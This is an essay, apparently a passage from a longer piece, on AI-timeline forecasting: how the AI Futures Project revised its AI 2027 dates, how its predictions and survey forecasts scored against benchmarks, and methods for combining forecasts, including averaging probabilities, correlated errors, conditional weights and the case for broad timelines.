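That month the group published *AI 2027*. Its medians since then have moved later and then earlier again:

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
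| December 2025 to January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In December 2025 the group's dates moved later, mainly because it had built a new model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did, in large part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Lifland and Jurkovic also later added a note saying that a bug in the old model's code had exaggerated these early speedups, which made its median about nine months too early.

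Lifland changed milestones between forecasts, so his views moved more than the dates suggest. He went from 2030 for a superhuman coder to early 2032 for an Automated Coder, which is somewhat easier to build, so the delay was greater than the difference between the dates. His latest forecast is for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. A SAR must also qualify as an Automated Coder, so he can't expect an Automated Coder any later than that. His date for an Automated Coder therefore moved at least two years earlier in less than three months.

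Part of the change between April and August may come from the full-speed condition the group adopted in August. Before then, Lifland and colleagues implied in their documentation that they allowed for political slowdowns, but some of them assumed there would be none.

Newspapers oversimplified the December revision. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the 2030s. The group replied that 2027 had been its *mode*, the single most likely year, and that journalists were comparing it with new medians. The mode and median can be far apart because a forecast usually has a long tail of late dates. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for TED-AI was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, and his median was 2030.

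When the group published the scenario, *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by a member of the team, described it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the team thought things would probably go more slowly. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for TED-AI moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's moved about three and a half years later.

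### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* made many predictions about the years before automation, and the group uses them to adjust its forecasts. If events follow the predicted course but more slowly, the later events should be delayed in proportion. In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted.

The grade depends on the averaging method. The 65% comes from averaging across categories such as computing power and revenue. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Both are higher because seven of the predictions are about computing power, which grew nearly as fast as predicted. The group preferred the lower figure because computing power was never its main uncertainty. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027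 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The group judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule, though the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, compared with three to nine months in the scenario. By August 2026 the group put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. It thought the section on coding automation in early 2026 had been very accurate, but it found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the scenario had predicted for the middle of the year. The group's biggest error was expecting public attention to grow much more than it did.

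In August, the group estimated that AI's speedup of AI research was further behind the scenario than most other measures. In November, it concluded from METR's report that the speedup was five months ahead. The group couldn't observe the speedup directly, and at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong, since AI didn't go from lagging to leading in three months. The other measures have not moved ahead in the same way, so "five months ahead" doesn't describe the scenario as a whole.

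### Predictions that have come due

Forecasters did better on questions about benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which 421 people, recruited mostly through a newsletter and social media, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
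|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

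The forecasts for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified were less bold than they look, because OpenAI's model o3 raised the best scores to 24% and about 72% soon after the survey opened. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey's outdated starting figure explains only part of the error, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold from its true level at the end of 2024, while many respondents expected it to double or triple.

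People also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median chances were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

$$\frac{0.4^2 + 0.7^2 + 0.35^2}{3} \approx 0.26$$

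Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. The median forecasts therefore did no better than always answering 50%, although three questions are far too few to judge any forecaster by.

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. We therefore can't use accuracy on benchmarks to decide whose date to trust, since someone could predict every score correctly and still be decades wrong about automation. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagree more about how much high scores mean than about how quickly scores will rise. Epoch AI also questions how much RE-Bench scores mean, because the benchmark's tasks are much tidier than real research.

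In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were much like non-experts'. If people always say "about 20 years", their answers contain almost no information about AI. But over eight years, the expected wait among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts fell from 45 years to 18, so they, at least, are not repeating a fixed number.

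Some well-known predictions are still unresolved. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that Anthropic's version of this forecast will have clearly failed by mid-2027. It also notes that Anthropic never made clear what probability it gave the forecast. A miss would count heavily against the company's judgement if it meant 90%, but would be the expected result if it meant 30%.

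### What a record of revisions can show

Good forecasters may change their dates often, because they should respond to evidence, but they shouldn't be able to predict which way they will move on average. If someone puts the chance of automation by 2030 at 40%, and thinks there is a 50% chance that next year's evidence will raise this to 60%, they must expect it to fall to 20% otherwise, so that the average stays at 40%. Anyone who expects to end up at 60% whatever happens should say 60% now. The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions, which is at least consistent with this rule.

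The revisions have also been large. In November 2025, Lifland's median for TED-AI was 2035. A year later, he and his colleagues put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* explains one reason for such jumps: when growth compounds, a small change in how fast it is accelerating can move the date a long way. The forecasts are therefore very sensitive to measurements, which are noisy.

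The group reported that its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration the group inferred from METR's report. One such surprise proves little, but others had also expected less. According to thezvi, Redwood Research's Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own staff had not expected a large one. These forecasters probably shared a wrong assumption, unless METR's estimate is too high.

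thezvi criticises them for a different reason. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5, so people who were shocked by a figure near 2 had apparently given the company's own statement little weight. Distrusting it was reasonable, given Anthropic's interests, but ignoring it was not.

We can learn more from this record about the forecasters' methods than about when automation will arrive. The forecasters have underestimated revenue, overestimated and then apparently underestimated AI's effect on research, and been fairly accurate about benchmarks. None of their forecasts of automated research has reached its date yet, and by the time one does, it will be too late to use the result to choose between forecasters.

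### Karnofsky's synthesis

Since no single method has earned enough trust to be used alone, people combine them. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines* (2021), drew on a survey and a set of technical reports, most of them by Open Philanthropy, where he was co-chief executive. Three of his sources gave chances by date:

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 20% | 50% | 70% |
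| Biological anchors | Over 10% | 50% by 2055 | 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own conclusion | Over 10% | 50% | About two-thirds |

He also used economic history. One report extended the long-run growth of the world economy and projected growth of more than 30% a year starting between 2043 and 2065. Another concluded that economics gives no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century. He used both reports and the semi-informative priors as evidence about the burden of proof, meaning how sceptical one should be before looking at AI itself.

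Karnofsky didn't say how much weight he gave each source, but we can roughly infer it from his numbers. The survey and the biological anchors average about 52% by 2060 and 75% by 2100. The semi-informative priors would need a weight of about 4% for 2060 and 15% for 2100 to bring those averages down to his own 50% and two-thirds. He seems to have let the priors moderate his forecast only slightly.

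Critics who looked for flaws in Karnofsky's synthesis in 2022 found that he had read the reports accurately and that his conclusion was reasonable. They wanted him to state how much weight he gave each source, and noted that six of the nine pieces he linked came from his own organisation. Karnofsky had disclosed this, and outside experts had reviewed most of the reports. He had also acknowledged that his sources all date something at least as capable as PASTA, so they should understate the chance of PASTA by any given year, but he didn't think this mattered much. The critics thought he should justify that view, because PASTA could arrive long before the milestones his sources date.

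The critics' own results depend heavily on how the forecasts are combined. They fitted a curve to each of the three sources, which gave chances of 69%, 80% and 18% by 2100. The plain average is 56%, but their two combined curves gave 74% and 77%. They also fitted each curve to only two dates, 2036 and 2100, so the one for biological anchors gave just 40% by 2060, although Cotra had put the chance at 50% by about 2050.

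The same sources' forecasts are now further apart. Surveyed researchers and Cotra have both moved theirs earlier, while the semi-informative priors now imply a lower chance of AGI by 2036. If someone repeated Karnofsky's exercise, the result would depend even more on the weight given to each source.

### Averaging chances instead of dates

Averaging the medians of two forecasts can produce a date that neither forecaster thinks likely. Suppose one forecaster is sure that automation will come between the start of 2028 and the start of 2032, with a median of 2030. The other expects it between 2030 and 2110, with a median of 2070. The average of the medians is 2050, but the first forecaster gives the 2040s no chance, and the second gives them only a one in eight chance.

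It is better to average the chances for each date:

$$F(t) = w_1F_1(t) + w_2F_2(t) + \dots$$

where each $w$ is the weight on a forecast and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the combined chance reaches 50% in late 2031. It reaches 90% only in 2094, because half of the weight is still on the forecaster who expects a long wait. The combined forecast keeps both views, while "2050" loses them.

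Even this median is sensitive to the weights. Lowering the first forecaster's weight from 50% to 40% moves the combined median from 2031 to 2043, but lowers the chance of automation by 2032 only from 51% to about 42%. When forecasters disagree this much, the chances of automation by a few chosen dates are more informative than any median.

In forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published in August, Kokotajlo put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at just under 90%, Halstead at 60% and Lifland at 50%. Their equally weighted average is about two-thirds. This average is legitimate because all three were forecasting the same milestone under the same condition. Averaging Lifland's date for a SAR with a survey's date for HLMI would combine answers to different questions.

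### When agreement counts for little

Averaging forecasts is sometimes too cautious, because two methods that rest on separate evidence should be more convincing together than either is alone. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance of automation by 2030, and each of two methods, used alone, would raise this to 50%. The average is 50%. But each method multiplies the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, so if their evidence is separate, using both raises the odds to 4:1, or 80%. If both rest on the same data, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 50%.

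We need to know what forecasting methods share before we take comfort from their agreement. Cotra and Davidson, for instance, both underestimated algorithmic progress partly because they relied on the same image-recognition study.

Forecasters also influence each other. Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, and said the main reason was an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing. In August 2026 he was struck that his three methods for dating an Automated Coder agreed "independently". But Lifland and colleagues say in a footnote that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift model when he chose his.

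A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of having more methods. If $n$ equally good estimates have errors with correlation $\rho$, they are worth as much as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The AI Futures Project used six methods in November, nearly all of them with data about Anthropic. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, which is only a guess, the six would be worth 1.2 independent methods.

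*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's review of the field, treats surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models as independent, and argues that the shift towards earlier dates is more credible because it appears in all three. Although the methods use different procedures, the people behind them watched the same models being released and read many of the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the review suggests. The review adds that all the methods share significant limitations.

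### How the condition changes the weights

Karnofsky's question assumes that automation will happen eventually, and this changes how much each forecast should count. For example, two models might start with equal weight, with the probability of eventual automation at 100% in Model A and 50% in Model B. Given that automation does happen, Model A should get two-thirds of the weight and Model B one-third when their dates are averaged.

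Imagine 100 possible futures, 50 from each model. Automation comes in all 50 of A's futures and in 25 of B's. The question tells us to ignore the 25 in which it never comes, and all of those are B's. Of the 75 that remain, 50 come from A, so A's weight is now two-thirds and B's is one-third. In general, if model $i$ has weight $w_i$ and gives automation a chance $p_i$ of ever happening, its new weight is

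$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,p_i}{w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots}$$

Suppose A gives automation a 90% chance of arriving by 2050, given that it ever arrives, and B gives it 20%. The correct weights give a combined forecast of $\frac{2}{3} \times 90\% + \frac{1}{3} \times 20\%$, or about 67%, whereas equal weights would give 55%. The unconditional forecasts lead to the same result. The overall chance of automation by 2050 is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2$, or 50%, and the chance that it ever arrives is 75%. Dividing the first by the second gives about 67%.

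Assuming that automation eventually happens therefore gives more weight to the dates from whichever model assigns it a higher probability. People who doubt that it will ever happen often also expect a long wait if it does, so the combined date usually moves earlier. It moves because the question excludes some of the futures in which model B would have been right, not because anyone has found that model A is more likely to be true.

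This step needs values of $p$ that reflect what forecasters actually believe, and published forecasts don't always provide them. Without a correction, the formula would favour the AI Impacts survey over Davidson's priors only because the survey's fitted curves always approach 100%, while his priors allow for AGI being impossible.

### Should the combined forecast be broad?

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that nearly everyone should spread their expectations over many years, because well-informed people disagree so much that a narrow forecast means treating many of one's peers as almost certainly wrong. Many of those people also have broad forecasts themselves. In early 2026 even Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of early dates, gave TED-AI a 10% chance of taking more than 25 years to arrive. By American presidential term, his forecast works out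 to a 28% chance that it arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later than that.

Ord thinks it is reasonable to average the distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. His own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. He also worries that many people who hear only a single year, such as 2027, may decide the whole subject has been discredited when that year ends without a transformed world.

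Ord wrote before METR's study, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts have since become much narrower. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, just over three years. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought a SAR would probably arrive within the next 14 months. These are easier milestones than Ord's, but forecasters also now have a measurement of how much AI is speeding up the research that would lead to those milestones.

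Others looked at the same evidence and narrowed their forecasts less. thezvi thinks a SAR in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam believes internal data from OpenAI and Google show real work falling further behind the forecasts each month. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs far more concrete evidence.

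Strong evidence can shift a forecast's median a long way without ruling out much later dates. Suppose someone puts 30% of their weight on a fast model, which gives an 85% chance of a SAR by the end of 2028, and 70% on a slow model, which gives a 15% chance. Their overall chance is 36%. If METR's findings are five times as likely under the fast model, its weight rises to 68% and the overall chance to 63%. The slow model keeps the other 32% of the weight, so if the fast model gives a 100% chance by 2040 and the slow one reaches 69% only in 2060, the combined forecast reaches 90% only in 2060.

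Recent evidence justifies earlier medians for the automation of AI research, but a three-year interval looks too narrow for forecasters whose medians have moved by that much within a year. The case for a broad forecast is even stronger for PASTA, because METR measured one company's progress on well-specified tasks, which is little evidence of how long laboratories and robots will take.

RAND's review supports this caution. It finds that the field has no resolved forecasts with which to check anyone's calibration, too little independent testing of its influential models, and benchmarks that often become useless within two years. Different definitions of AGI explain only some of the disagreement, since people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. (Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, which its human authors then checked and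 revised.)

The review recommends using forecasts to prepare for several possible futures, and asking how the dates would change under different policies. The AI Futures Project has begun to do this by simulating the leading company's training runs, which lets it estimate the effect of limiting computing power. RAND also suggests choosing in advance which observations should make people abandon a late forecast, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26% of the company's research in August, so the second could happen within months if "leading" the work counts as automating it.
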